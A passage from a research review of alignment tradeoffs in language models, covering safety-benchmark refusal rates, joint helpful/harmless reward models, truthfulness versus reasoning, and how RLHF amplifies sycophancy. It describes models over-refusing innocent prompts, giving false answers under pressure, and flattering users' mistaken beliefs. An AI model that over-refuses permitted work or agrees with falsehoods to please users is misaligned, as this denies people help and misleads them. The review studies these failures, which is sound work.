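| Qwen3.5, 4 billion | 78.5 | 85.2 | 98.6 | 73.4 |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion | 79.6 | 85.6 | 99.5 | 76.3 |
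| Phi-4, 14 billion | 86.3 | 99.0 | 56.8 | 75.1 |
| Claude 3.5 | 67.2 | 99.3 | 70.5 | 75.1 |
| GPT-5 | 87.9 | 95.6 | 90.2 | 81.8 |

Qwen3.5's scores on innocent prompts and harmful requests each rose by only about one point or less between 4 and 27 billion parameters, an almost sevenfold increase in size. Most of the overall gain came from other tests, especially fairness tests.

Phi-4 has about half as many parameters as the larger Qwen3.5 model but scored higher on both innocent prompts and ordinary harmful requests. A lack of parameters is therefore unlikely to explain the larger model's errors on these tests. But Phi-4 was far weaker against jailbreaks, so it is not better aligned overall. The two developers may have prepared for different kinds of harmful prompt.

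Across all the models, those more willing to answer innocent prompts tended to be less resistant to jailbreaks (correlation −0.39) and less likely to respond safely to harmful requests (−0.22). Deniz and colleagues call this a safety tax. It affects large models too. Their examples of high safety with reduced helpfulness include Claude 4.5 and OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open model.

A correlation across models from different developers cannot show that helpfulness and harmlessness must conflict, because each developer chooses how cautious to make its models. GPT-5 scored above 87 on all three measures. Deniz and colleagues also found that models with the same base but different post-training often differed more in their safety profiles than models from unrelated developers did.

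### Joint training in reward models

*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* offers a more controlled comparison. The researchers trained 54 reward models from two families of small language models, using three sizes of SmolLM2 and three of GPT-2. They trained each size on helpfulness data, harmlessness data or both, with three random starts for each combination of model and data. The data came from HH-RLHF, Bai and colleagues' public collection of comparisons.

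The researchers measured what joint training preserves with a score called retention. Retention is the share of test items the joint model judged correctly, out of those that at least one of the two single-goal models judged correctly. It averaged 0.567 on helpfulness tests and 0.623 on harmlessness tests.

Low retention can exaggerate the damage, because a single-goal model can be right for a bad reason. On one set of trick questions, where the worse answer looks more helpful, the harmlessness-only models chose correctly 74% of the time. On an easy set, where the better answer usually looks more helpful, they were right only 18% of the time. They seem to have picked whichever answer looked less helpful. If joint training removes this habit, retention falls on the trick questions even though the model has lost no real skill.

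The joint models averaged 50.3% accuracy on the helpfulness tests, only slightly below the 51.3% of the helpfulness-only models. On the harmlessness tests, they averaged 61%, compared with 71% for the harmlessness-only models. The losses were largest on two sets of prompts. On Do Not Answer, a set of questions that models should refuse, the joint models preferred a refusal in 31% of cases, compared with 89% for the harmlessness-only models. On a set of dangerous requests, the rates were 42% and 96%.

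XSTest, one of the harmlessness tests, includes both unsafe prompts and innocent ones that sound alarming. The harmlessness-only models preferred a refusal for 99% of the unsafe prompts but preferred an answer for only 6% of the innocent ones. The helpfulness-only models scored 12% and 91%. Each pair of scores adds up to just over 100%, and a model that could not distinguish the two kinds of prompt would total about 100%. The joint models scored 86% and 64%, a total of 150%, so even these small networks could learn much of the distinction.

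### Did the loss fall with size?

The study's appendices give results for each base model. In the next table, the loss from joint training is the average accuracy of the two single-goal models on held-out comparisons, minus the joint model's accuracy. The last column averages the joint model's scores on XSTest's unsafe and innocent prompts, so a model that always refuses scores 50%.

| Base model | Loss from joint training, points | Retention, helpfulness tests | Retention, harmlessness tests | XSTest average |
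|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 135 million | 6.1 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 68% |
| SmolLM2, 360 million | 4.0 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 78% |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | 1.0 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 83% |
| GPT-2 small, 124 million | 4.8 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 72% |
| GPT-2 medium, 355 million | 3.5 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 75% |
| GPT-2 large, 774 million | 5.9 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 74% |

In SmolLM2, the loss shrank from six points to one as the models grew, and every other measure improved. This is the best evidence in this section for a capacity conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. The loss is measured against single-goal models of the same size, so the fact that larger models are better at most tasks would not by itself reduce it.

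GPT-2 followed the same pattern from small to medium but not from medium to large. The large joint models varied much more between random starts than the others, and even the large helpfulness-only models were less accurate than the medium ones. The training settings may have been a poor fit for GPT-2 large, so its result is weak evidence that interference persists at greater size.

The SmolLM2 result does not isolate the effect of width, because the three models also differ in depth and in the amount of text they were pretrained on. A better-trained base model might already represent the difference between a dangerous request and an innocent one, which would make joint training easier at any width. Separating these explanations would require models of several widths with the same pretraining data.

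### Do shared neurons mean too few neurons?

The researchers then looked for the neurons behind each goal. They selected the 10% of neurons with the highest average activity on that goal's data and removed them by setting their activity to zero. Removing the harmlessness neurons from the harmlessness-only models lowered accuracy on harmlessness tests by 12 points and slightly raised it on helpfulness tests. Removing the helpfulness neurons from the helpfulness-only models lowered accuracy on helpfulness tests by 7 points and raised it on harmlessness tests by about 5.

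*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* interprets the gains as evidence that each set of neurons suppresses the opposing goal. However, removing neurons could produce the same pattern by damaging the model generally, because a damaged model that chooses between two answers drifts towards 50%, which raises low scores and lowers high ones. The harmlessness-only models' scores rose from 6% to 33% on XSTest's innocent prompts and fell from 99% to 71% on its unsafe ones. The researchers also found that removing the neurons pushed reward scores towards zero, as general damage would.

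About 50% of the neurons that were important for either goal were important for both. Random selections with the same number of neurons in each layer overlapped by about 30%. The next test removed different groups of neurons from the joint models.

| Neurons removed from the joint models | Change on harmlessness tests, points | Change on helpfulness tests, points |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by both goals | −10.0 | −4.4 |
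| Harmlessness only | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| Helpfulness only | 0.0 | −0.8 |

With a 50% overlap, the shared group has about twice as many neurons as each of the other groups, but its effect was more than twice as large, so the number of neurons alone does not explain the difference.

The researchers used activation patching to test whether the two goals use these neurons in compatible ways. They ran a single-goal model on an input, copied the activity of its shared neurons into the joint model and recorded how the joint model's accuracy changed. They scored the result +1 if patches from the two single-goal models changed accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they changed it in opposite directions. The average was −0.50 on harmlessness tests, compared with +0.38 for random neurons, and −0.04 on helpfulness tests, compared with +0.09 for random neurons. The evidence of opposition therefore comes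 almost entirely from the harmlessness tests.

The study concludes that the goals compete for the same neurons, but this does not necessarily mean that the model has too few neurons. All the reward models of a given size start from the same base model, so neurons that are very active on ordinary text are likely to appear in both selections, whatever the goal. Comparing the selections with the most active neurons on unrelated text would test this, but comparing them with random selections does not.

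The patching result could also occur without a shortage of capacity. Suppose one neuron detects that an answer complies with the request. The helpfulness-only model would use it to raise the reward, and the harmlessness-only model would use it to lower the reward. Copying the neuron's activity from each of these models could then push the joint model in opposite directions, even if thousands of other neurons were free. The joint model needs to combine "complies" with "the request is dangerous", and it might fail to learn how because of its data or training.

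If neurons were scarce, we would expect the joint models to rely on nearly all of them. Yet removing the neurons that were important for only one goal hardly affected accuracy. The study reports only the average overlap and does not show whether it falls as models grow. A stronger test would be to widen the feed-forward layers of one model, train it on the same data, and check whether both the overlap and the drop in performance from joint training shrink.

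### Can the training labels contradict each other?

Some of the conflict may already be in the HH-RLHF dataset. Bai and colleagues let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and gave them different instructions for each half of the data. In one half, crowdworkers asked for help and chose the better answer. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful answer, which a reward model then learns to score lower.

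Suppose people in both halves of the data ask how to pick a lock, and the model offers each of them the same two answers, instructions and a refusal. A worker who wants help and a worker looking for harmful behaviour would both choose the instructions. The first choice trains the reward model to prefer the instructions, but the second trains it to prefer the refusal, because that worker's choice marks the more harmful answer. If nothing else in the conversations differs, this is an objective conflict, and no reward model can fit both labels.

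Such contradictions probably explain little of the loss in the smallest SmolLM2 model, because they would also limit larger models, and the 1.7-billion-parameter joint model came within about one point of the single-goal average on the held-out data.

The held-out data could hide some contradictions, however. After each choice, the helpfulness conversations continued with the better answer and the harmlessness conversations with the worse one. A conversation's earlier replies may therefore reveal which half of the data it came from, and a reward model could use that clue to apply the right standard. The clue would be missing in a new conversation that begins with a dangerous request. This could help explain why the 1.7-billion-parameter joint models preferred a refusal for only 69% of dangerous requests in an outside test, despite their small loss on the held-out data. Bai and colleagues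 suspected that the difference between the halves causes subtle problems in reinforcement learning.

### Different training at the same size

Changing the training method while holding size and topic constant shows how much the method alone can matter. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) applied six preference-training methods to SmolLM3-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, using versions of UltraFeedback and rank-16 adapters throughout. The methods included DPO, GRPO and PPO, the reinforcement learning method long used with reward models. The other three, SimPO, ORPO and KTO, learn from preference data without a separate reward model.

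The table gives average scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation in which another language model grades the answers from 1 to 10.

| Model | Before training | ORPO | Range of the other five methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 4.84 | 4.70 | 4.59–4.94 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.33 | 2.12 | 6.23–6.62 |
| Qwen3-4B | 7.35 | 5.41 | 7.28–7.39 |

The Llama model lost two thirds of its score with ORPO and improved slightly with SimPO. Limited capacity cannot explain the loss, since the model and the adapter rank were the same with both methods. But Sinha and colleagues gave ORPO a learning rate ten times as high as those of DPO, SimPO and KTO, so the settings, rather than ORPO itself, could have caused much of the loss.

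Sinha and colleagues also tested how well a linear probe could tell preferred answers from rejected ones using the models' hidden states. In SmolLM3, the best probe was right 77% of the time before training, 82% after GRPO and 92% after KTO. Training did not widen the hidden state, so the original model had not reached the limit of how clearly a state of that width can represent this preference. But the KTO model scored slightly lower than the original on MT-Bench, so the clearer internal representation did not produce better answers.

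DPO and ORPO made the preference harder to read in Llama and Qwen, apparently in different ways. Sinha and colleagues used an additional network to match features before and after training, and found that DPO had rotated many shared features while ORPO had weakened them. They did not test whether these changes caused the differences in behaviour. The experiment also does not show which method best reconciles helpfulness with harmlessness, because UltraFeedback combines several qualities into one preference.

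## Why do some small models become less truthful as they get better at reasoning?

A model can lose truthfulness before post-training begins. In *The Alignment Tax Is Not a Law of Nature* (May 2026), Adil Amin studied 63 base models, which have only learned to predict text. Amin found that small models in a family tend to become less truthful as their reasoning improves, while above a certain size both improve together. Amin makes the most direct claim that a lack of capacity is the cause, and blames a narrow output layer, so capacity here means width.

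### How Amin measures the tradeoff

Amin tests models on HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible ending to a description of an everyday situation. He treats the score as a measure of reasoning, although Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) warn in *Benchmark Profiling* that such scores mask the mix of skills a task demands. Amin also uses the MC1 version of TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite popular misconceptions and gives several answer choices, only one of which is correct.

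The coupling between truthfulness and reasoning is the change in TruthfulQA score divided by the change in HellaSwag score from one model size to the next. If HellaSwag rises by 10 points and TruthfulQA falls by 6.4, the coupling is −0.64, which is Amin's value for Pythia at one billion parameters. Amin calls anything below −0.1 a tax and anything above +0.1 a bonus.

In the Pythia family, the two scores had a correlation of −0.989 below the threshold. Amin estimates that the correlation changes sign at about 3.5 billion parameters, with a 95% interval of 2.9 to 13.4 billion. The threshold varies widely between families, from 0.12 billion parameters in OPT to 7 billion in Falcon. Width doesn't explain this variation. OPT's smallest model has 768 dimensions and is already at its family's threshold, while the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model has 2,560 and is still below its own.

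The correlation of −0.989 is also unusually strong. *CAPE* (Amin, 2026), the study's online dashboard, reports a correlation of −0.53 for all models below the threshold, so HellaSwag scores account for only about 28% of the variation in TruthfulQA scores. It describes the change as a crossover instead of a sharp transition.

The significance test also has a problem. Amin reports a p-value of 0.00004 from a permutation test, which shuffles the scores to see how often chance produces a correlation this strong. Only six Pythia models have fewer than 3.5 billion parameters, and six scores have 720 possible orders, so the p-value could not be below about 0.0014. A value of 0.00004 requires at least eight models. Pythia comes in eight sizes, so the calculation may have included the two models above the threshold. If it did, such a strong negative correlation would be hard to reconcile with a reversal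 above the threshold.

Small differences in score can also change the sign of the coupling. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so one point is about eight questions. If HellaSwag rises by five points between two sizes, eight answers can move the coupling from −0.1 to +0.1. EleutherAI has published repeat runs of the two smallest Pythia models with different random seeds, which could help estimate this noise.

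### Dividing by width

Amin's first argument for a width limit is that dividing both scores by the model's width turns the negative correlation positive in all five families tested. The division alone can produce this result. The next table shows two invented models, one ten times as wide as the other.

| | Width 512 | Width 5,120 |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 30 | 60 |
| TruthfulQA | 25 | 20 |
| HellaSwag ÷ (width/512) | 30 | 6 |
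| TruthfulQA ÷ (width/512) | 25 | 2 |

The original scores move in opposite directions, but the divided scores both fall, so the correlation changes from −1 to +1. The same would happen to any two positive scores that grow less than tenfold. The division also makes the wider model look five times worse at HellaSwag, although it got twice as many answers right. Amin acknowledges that a shared, growing denominator can create a spurious positive correlation, and relies on a more direct test.

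### What did the wider projection change?

Amin proposes that reasoning and truthfulness support each other inside the model, but that the output projection, the matrix that scores possible next tokens, is too narrow to express both.

To test this, Amin compared the average representations of 16 reasoning prompts and 16 truthfulness prompts in Pythia-1B. Amin also calls the cosine similarity between them "coupling", but this differs from the ratio of score changes. The cosine was 0.725 in the hidden state and 0.639 after the output projection. When Amin substituted a wider projection without retraining the model, the cosine rose to 0.805.

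A wider matrix cannot recover information that is missing from the hidden state. The softmax bottleneck, for example, depends on the hidden state's width, which did not change. The new projection also changed the original relationship by making the cosine higher than it was in the hidden state.

A matrix can raise the cosine between two vectors without adding any dimensions. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, so their cosine is zero. Tripling the first coordinate gives (3, 1) and (3, −1), whose cosine is 0.8. The wider projection may have similarly stretched some directions more than others.

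The results at other sizes also fit the theory poorly. Pythia-410M is narrower and in the size range where the benchmark scores conflict, but its ordinary output projection raised the cosine by 0.15, so the proposed bottleneck was absent from a model that should have had the tradeoff. Amin suggests that Pythia-1B's projection had learned to handle separate directions before the hidden states became cooperative. But each Pythia model trains from scratch, so the 1B model did not inherit a projection from a smaller one. Supporting this explanation would require evidence from different stages of the 1B model's own training.

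Most importantly, the reported outcome of the test is a cosine. Showing that the projection causes the tradeoff would require evidence that a wider projection improves the model's answers on TruthfulQA without lowering its HellaSwag score.

### Can a cosine show that two abilities cooperate?

Average hidden states can be similar because of features unrelated to reasoning or truthfulness. Suppose two average hidden states are (3, 1) and (3, −1), where the first coordinate represents something common to all the prompts, such as English grammar, and the second represents what distinguishes the two kinds of prompt. Their cosine is 0.8 even though their second coordinates are opposite. A fair test would subtract the common part or compare the result with the cosine for two unrelated topics, such as cooking and sport.

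Amin also reports that 38 of 40 models had no attention heads in which reasoning and truthfulness competed. The two count as competing in a head only if the cosine between their directions is below −0.5 for more than half of the prompt pairs. Unrelated directions have a cosine near zero, so they would not count as competing.

The internal measure also does not rise steadily with width. In OPT, Amin found that it increased from 0.514 at 125 million parameters to 0.876 at 13 billion, then fell to 0.356 at 30 billion, even though that model is wider. Amin interprets the fall as the start of a second transition, but we would not expect it if the cause were simply a shortage of width.

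### Did steering make the answers truer?

Amin then tried to correct small models by adding a "truth direction" to the hidden state a quarter of the way through the network. The direction was the average difference between hidden states for truthful and untruthful text. According to the study's abstract, this corrected 60% of misaligned outputs in a small model. However, the detailed results give the share of prompts on which adding the direction changed the output: 60% for Pythia-410M, 30% for Pythia-1B and 20% for Pythia-2.8B.

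Steering can change an answer without making it truer. In one example, the model was asked what follows if all birds can fly and penguins are birds. Without steering, it drifted to the subject of trade with Canada. With steering, it called the Antarctic a paradise for penguins, which is closer to the topic but doesn't answer the question. Amin assumes that the outputs steering left unchanged were already reasonable, so the experiment has no independent count of errors before and after steering.

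The decline from 60% to 20% could also mean that the same intervention disturbs larger models less. Researchers could test this by adding a random vector of the same length and having graders judge whether the answers are true without knowing which ones came from steering.

Amin's equation for predicting benchmark scores has better support. After fitting it to Pythia, Amin applied it to Llama 2 and reported an average error of 5.6%, compared with 10 to 15% for several polynomial curves. This suggests that scores in the two families follow similar trends, but it does not show what causes them.

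### Learning to repeat human mistakes

The design of *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) suggests another explanation. It contains questions that some people would answer falsely because of a common misconception. The questions are meant to elicit imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that are likely in a model's training text. A model that predicts human text better may repeat more of these falsehoods.

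This applies to Amin's version of the test. *HalluLens* (2025) explains that in MC1, a model's choice is the answer with the highest log-probability. Suppose that in the training text, 60% of the answers to "What happens if you smash a mirror?" mention seven years of bad luck, and 40% mention broken glass. A model that has learned nothing about the subject might choose correctly half the time, while a perfect predictor of the text would always choose bad luck. Making the model wider would not help, because training rewards the false answer.

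HellaSwag tests whether a model can recognise how a description plausibly continues, so better text prediction can raise that score while lowering the TruthfulQA score. In this example, the objectives of matching the training text and answering truthfully conflict, because a model of any size that matches the text will give the false answer. This tradeoff can occur even if the two abilities do not compete for dimensions.

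Lin and colleagues tested whether their questions were difficult for some other reason. They changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. Larger models answered these versions more truthfully in every model family. On paraphrases of the original questions, the largest GPT-3 and GPT-Neo/J models still did worse than the smaller ones. The wording of the questions is therefore unlikely to explain most of the decline.

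The way they chose questions could have exaggerated the decline, however. They removed questions that the largest GPT-3 model consistently answered correctly, which left 437, and then wrote another 380 without testing them on the model. On those 380, GPT-3's average truth score fell from 0.378 at 350 million parameters to 0.258 at 6.7 billion, then rose slightly to 0.284 at 175 billion. So most of the decline remained, but the largest model no longer did worst.

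When models wrote their own answers, small ones also got credit for truthfulness when they said little. "No comment", for example, counts as true but not as informative. The table gives the percentage of answers that human judges placed in each category.

| Model | True | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 350 million | 37.0 | 72.7 | 14.2 |
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion | 31.9 | 86.3 | 19.3 |
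| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 23.6 | 95.5 | 19.3 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 20.4 | 97.6 | 18.2 |
| GPT-Neo, 125 million | 43.6 | 54.3 | 10.3 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 26.8 | 90.0 | 18.2 |

The smallest model in each family gave the most true answers but the fewest that were both true and informative. But evasive answers can hardly explain why larger models also did worse on multiple-choice questions.

When the prompt encouraged truthfulness, the largest GPT-3 model's share of true answers rose from 20% to 58%, with no change to its weights. But its share of informative answers fell from 98% to 63%, and the share that were both true and informative rose only from 18% to 21%. Most of the improvement therefore came from cautious answers that gave little information.

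Features of the reference answers, such as their length, are another possible source of error. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six of these features, including length and number of negations. Without access to the questions, it identified the correct answer 68.9% of the time in TruthfulQA's newer two-choice version. Its accuracy fell to 62.5% when the count of negations was removed. Negative answers are often right when a question contains a misconception, so this does not make every such question invalid. But if a model becomes more or less likely to choose short or negative answers, its score could change even if its knowledge does not. Amin used a different format, MC1, where this effect may be larger or smaller.

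### Why can the decline reverse?

As models grow, their truthfulness often falls and then starts to rise again, a pattern called U-shaped scaling. The rise would not happen if better prediction only made models more likely to repeat falsehoods. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) attribute the original decline on TruthfulQA to models imitating unwanted patterns in their training data. They warn that it is hard to predict whether larger models will overcome this kind of failure.

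In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested models of up to 540 billion parameters on 11 other tasks on which larger models had seemed to do worse. As models grew, performance fell and then rose on six tasks, kept falling on four and rose on one. On some of the six tasks where performance recovered, the largest model was still no better than the smallest. They speculate that medium-sized models learn an easier "distractor task" that interferes with the real one, and that large models learn to ignore it.

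On TruthfulQA, the distractor task could be to recall the popular answer, and the real task to recognise that the question calls for the literal truth. A model that predicts text better might use context to do this, since a misconception is, for example, a less likely answer in an encyclopedia than in a casual conversation. A larger model would then be better at telling these contexts apart, even if reasoning and truthfulness had never competed for capacity.

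Results for DeepMind's Gopher family show that a decline is not inevitable. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reports MC1 scores of 22.5% at 1.4 billion parameters, 25.3% at 7.1 billion and 27.3% at 280 billion, using Lin and colleagues' original format. Random guessing would score 22.6%, so the smallest model showed no measurable truthfulness on this test. When the prompt listed the possible answers and included ten worked examples, the scores were 22.0%, 22.9% and 43.7%.

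Post-training can also change the trend. Lin and colleagues report that Anthropic's early models became more truthful at large sizes after they were trained to behave as if they had a prompt encouraging helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Without this training, they showed the same decline as GPT-3.

The joint improvement above Amin's threshold is less surprising than the decline below it. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that models tend to improve on many tests at once, so a single dimension of general capability dominates benchmark results. Amin's correlation of +0.72 between coding and science scores in leading models fits this finding, but neither test measures truthfulness.

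### How much depends on the training recipe?

Amin's comparisons suggest that a model's size does not determine how reasoning and truthfulness are related. The two cooperated in only 3% of attention heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B but in 100% of heads in the newer Qwen3-1.7B, and the internal coupling rose from 0.025 to 0.830. Amin attributes the difference to better data but acknowledges that other parts of the training also changed.

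The two models also differ in width, which may have contributed. Qwen3-1.7B has 2,048 dimensions and Qwen2.5-1.5B has 1,536. But narrowness alone did not create competing heads, because Amin found none in the Pythia family, which includes much narrower models.

These values also have the weaknesses of the cosine measure. Amin also reports exactly 0.830 for Qwen2.5-3B and for nearly every layer of Qwen2.5-7B. Such different networks would probably not agree to three decimal places if the measure captured what each had learned.

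Phi models, which learn mainly from curated and synthetic text, had about the same coupling between reasoning and truthfulness at one billion parameters as models trained on web text did at ten billion. We would expect this if imitation causes the tradeoff, because a model trained on text with fewer misconceptions has fewer to repeat. If a fixed capacity limit were the cause, the difference should not be so large.

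The Gemma results are harder to interpret because the new architecture in Gemma 4 does not seem necessary for high coupling. Amin attributes a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model's coupling of 0.871 to distillation and this architecture, and compares the model with standard models of more than 13 billion parameters. But a Gemma 3 model of the same size, without the new architecture, had a higher coupling of 0.965.

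Comparing benchmark scores avoids the problems with cosines. Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B have the same depth and width (16 layers and 2,048 dimensions), but Amin reports a coupling of −0.64 for Pythia and zero for OLMo. The comparison is imperfect because each coupling also depends on another model in the same family, and the size gap between the two models differs between families.

Amin accepts that developers can remove the tradeoff in small models and calls the threshold a design parameter. The results support that practical conclusion better than the idea of a bottleneck at the output. Size may determine when the tradeoff disappears under one recipe, but another recipe can remove it at a similar size.

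### How could an experiment isolate width?

An experiment on width would need to keep the training text, its order, the tokenizer, the number of training tokens and the network's depth the same. It would also need to tune the learning rate for each width, so that a poor setting is not mistaken for a capacity limit. The Pythia models meet some of these conditions, since they all saw the same data in the same order (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, *Pythia*, 2023), but their depth and parameter count vary as well as their width.

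*Effective Does Not Mean Useful*, a 2026 study of how interchangeable a network's parts are, has a cleaner design. It compares models with widths of 576, 768 and 1,152, all with 12 layers and the same data and training procedure. A second series keeps the width at 768 and varies the depth from 9 to 18 layers. Testing both series on truthfulness would show whether width has an effect that depth does not, although wider models would still have more parameters.

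The alternative is to keep the parameter count constant and trade depth for width, but this can change how well the model predicts text. In the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), a 36-layer model consistently outperformed a wider 9-layer model with the same 1.01 billion parameters. But in *Loopback Transformer* (2026), the standard models with about 374 million parameters did best at 24 layers and worse at 64. If imitation causes the decline in truthfulness, any such difference in prediction could affect TruthfulQA scores on its own.

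Researchers could avoid this problem by comparing models with similar losses. *The Depth Delusion* (2026) includes a suitable pair. One model has 12 layers, a width of 2,560 and a loss of 2.847. The other has 48 layers, a width of 1,280 and a loss of 2.839. Their parameter counts are also close, at 1.21 and 1.08 billion.

If narrowness causes the tradeoff, the wider model should be more truthful at a similar level of reasoning. If imitation causes it, the two should have similar TruthfulQA scores, because they predict text about equally well. The test would need several random seeds for each model, along with Lin and colleagues' trivia questions to check for a general difference in ability. Testing the output projection itself would require another set of models, trained from scratch, that differ only in the width of the final hidden state.

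## Does the conflict between helpfulness and honesty come from the reward?

Much of the conflict can come from the reward. People often like answers that agree with them, so training on their preferences can teach a model to agree with a user who is wrong. But a small model may also agree because it lacks the knowledge to see the mistake. Telling these causes apart requires separating several qualities that are all called honesty.

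### Four kinds of honesty

| Quality | Example of a failure | Can missing knowledge cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The model has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia and says so | Yes |
| Sincerity: saying what the model internally represents as true | It represents the capital as Canberra but says Sydney when offered a tip | No |
| Admitting uncertainty | It has no information about the capital but confidently names a city | Partly: it needs to detect the gap, not fill it |
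| Not flattering the user | It agrees with a user who thinks the capital is Sydney | Sometimes: it cannot correct a mistake it cannot recognise |

The tip example comes from a training proposal in Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The proposal concerns a 2-billion-parameter model that gives the right answer to a neutral question but a false answer under pressure. More stored knowledge would not fix that, because the model already has the fact.

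Researchers usually separate flattery from ignorance by asking a model each question twice, once neutrally and once with the user's mistaken opinion added. If the model answers correctly only when asked neutrally, missing knowledge is unlikely to be the cause of the error.

### How preference training amplifies agreement

Sycophancy is the tendency to affirm a user's view even when it is wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can strengthen this tendency. They count agreement as sycophancy only when the prompt conveys the false belief, and exclude mistakes the model would make anyway.

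In RLHF, a number β sets the weight of the reward relative to the penalty for moving away from the model's original behaviour. The best policy under this tradeoff multiplies the original probability of each answer by *e*^(β × reward), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. High-reward answers therefore become more common.

Suppose the original model agrees with a user's false belief with probability *q* and corrects it otherwise. Let *M*₁ be the average of *e*^(β × reward) over its agreeing answers and *M*₀ the average over its corrections. Then

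agreement after training = *qM*₁ / (*qM*₁ + (1 − *q*)*M*₀)

Agreement rises exactly when *M*₁ is larger than *M*₀. The next table assumes that every agreeing answer earns one point more than every correction.

| Agreement before training | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 60% |
| 20% | 40% | 97% |
| 50% | 73% | 99% |

Shapira and colleagues point out that the change is proportional to *q*(1 − *q*), so training hardly affects a model that is confident in its own knowledge regardless of what the user thinks. The first row supports this only when optimization is weak. With a strong enough reward, a model that almost always corrected the user ends up agreeing most of the time.

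### When do the preferences favour agreement?

Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers through the Bradley-Terry model, which sets the difference between two answers' rewards equal to the log-odds that a rater prefers the first. These log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that the rater prefers the first answer and the probability that the rater prefers the second. Only pairs with one agreeing answer and one correction can show whether raters favour agreement. Shapira and colleagues average the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer over these pairs and call the result the mixed-pair bias. If it is positive, agreeing answers get a higher average reward, and weak optimization makes the model more sycophantic.

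Agreement can win most comparisons and still have a negative mixed-pair bias. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so fawning that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons, but the bias is −0.09 because the rare heavy losses outweigh the many narrow wins.

In the same example, the average stops determining the outcome after only a little optimization. At β = 1, agreement would rise from 50% to 57% despite the negative bias, because training mostly drops the fawning answers and keeps the agreeing ones that raters liked.

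Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared misconceptions have a stronger effect when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. If so, using separate raters should reduce sycophancy, but Shapira and colleagues did not test this.

### What do real reward models favour?

To see how often rewards favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from sources such as TruthfulQA and added a user's mistaken belief or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The answers endorsing the mistake had the higher average score on about 30 to 40% of prompts, and the corrections scored higher on the rest.

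They then sampled several answers per prompt from an ordinary instruction-tuned model and kept the one with the highest reward. Taking more samples made the chosen answer more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and more truthful on the others. The sign of the reward gap therefore predicted the direction of change, even though a different model had written the answers used to measure the gap.

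This part of the evidence does not show that biased raters caused the gap, because the experiment scored answers with reward models, and a reward model may score a false answer higher because it cannot identify the true one. The theory rules this out by assuming a reward model with unlimited data and capacity, but in practice a small reward model could add its own errors.

The proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising is (1/β) log(*M*₁/*M*₀), or zero if agreement would not rise without a penalty. In the example where agreement has a one-point advantage, a one-point penalty cancels it. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among policies no more sycophantic than the original model, the resulting policy is the closest to the one ordinary RLHF produces.

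A model that agreed with 20% of false beliefs before training would still agree with 20% afterwards, so the correction keeps training from increasing sycophancy but does not eliminate it. It also requires a reliable way to detect agreement and a way to tell which beliefs are false. Setting a separate penalty for each prompt would be impractical, so a developer would use one average penalty for all prompts. Other researchers had already reduced sycophancy by subtracting an agreement signal when choosing among sampled answers, but Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their correction.

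### Why a larger model does not remove the cause

The formula for the best policy contains no parameter count. It describes what a model with unlimited capacity would do under this reward, so extra capacity only lets a real model follow the reward more closely. On prompts where raters prefer agreement, the result is the same kind of objective conflict as in the Great Wall case. Shapira and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which sycophancy tended to increase with model size.

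But the conflict depends on more than the reward in the latest round of training. In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) inferred how much weight each language model gave to being informative and to being kind in situations where a speaker must comment on someone's work, such as a cake that deserves one star. They tested all eight combinations of two starting models of about 7 billion parameters, two feedback datasets and two training methods. The starting model seemed to matter more than the dataset or the method, and the largest shifts came in the first quarter of training.

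This finding weakens the idea that any one preference dataset determines the balance, but it doesn't rule out rewards as the cause. Both starting models were already instruction-tuned, which may have included preference training by their developers. In half of the combinations, the same reward model scored the answers regardless of which dataset supplied the prompts, which would make the datasets look less important.

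### Larger models exploited users less in one setting and more in two

If a shortage of capacity caused models to please users at the expense of the users' interests, larger models should do it less. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) used GRPO to train 11 instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in three simulated environments. Another language model predicted how satisfied the user would be.

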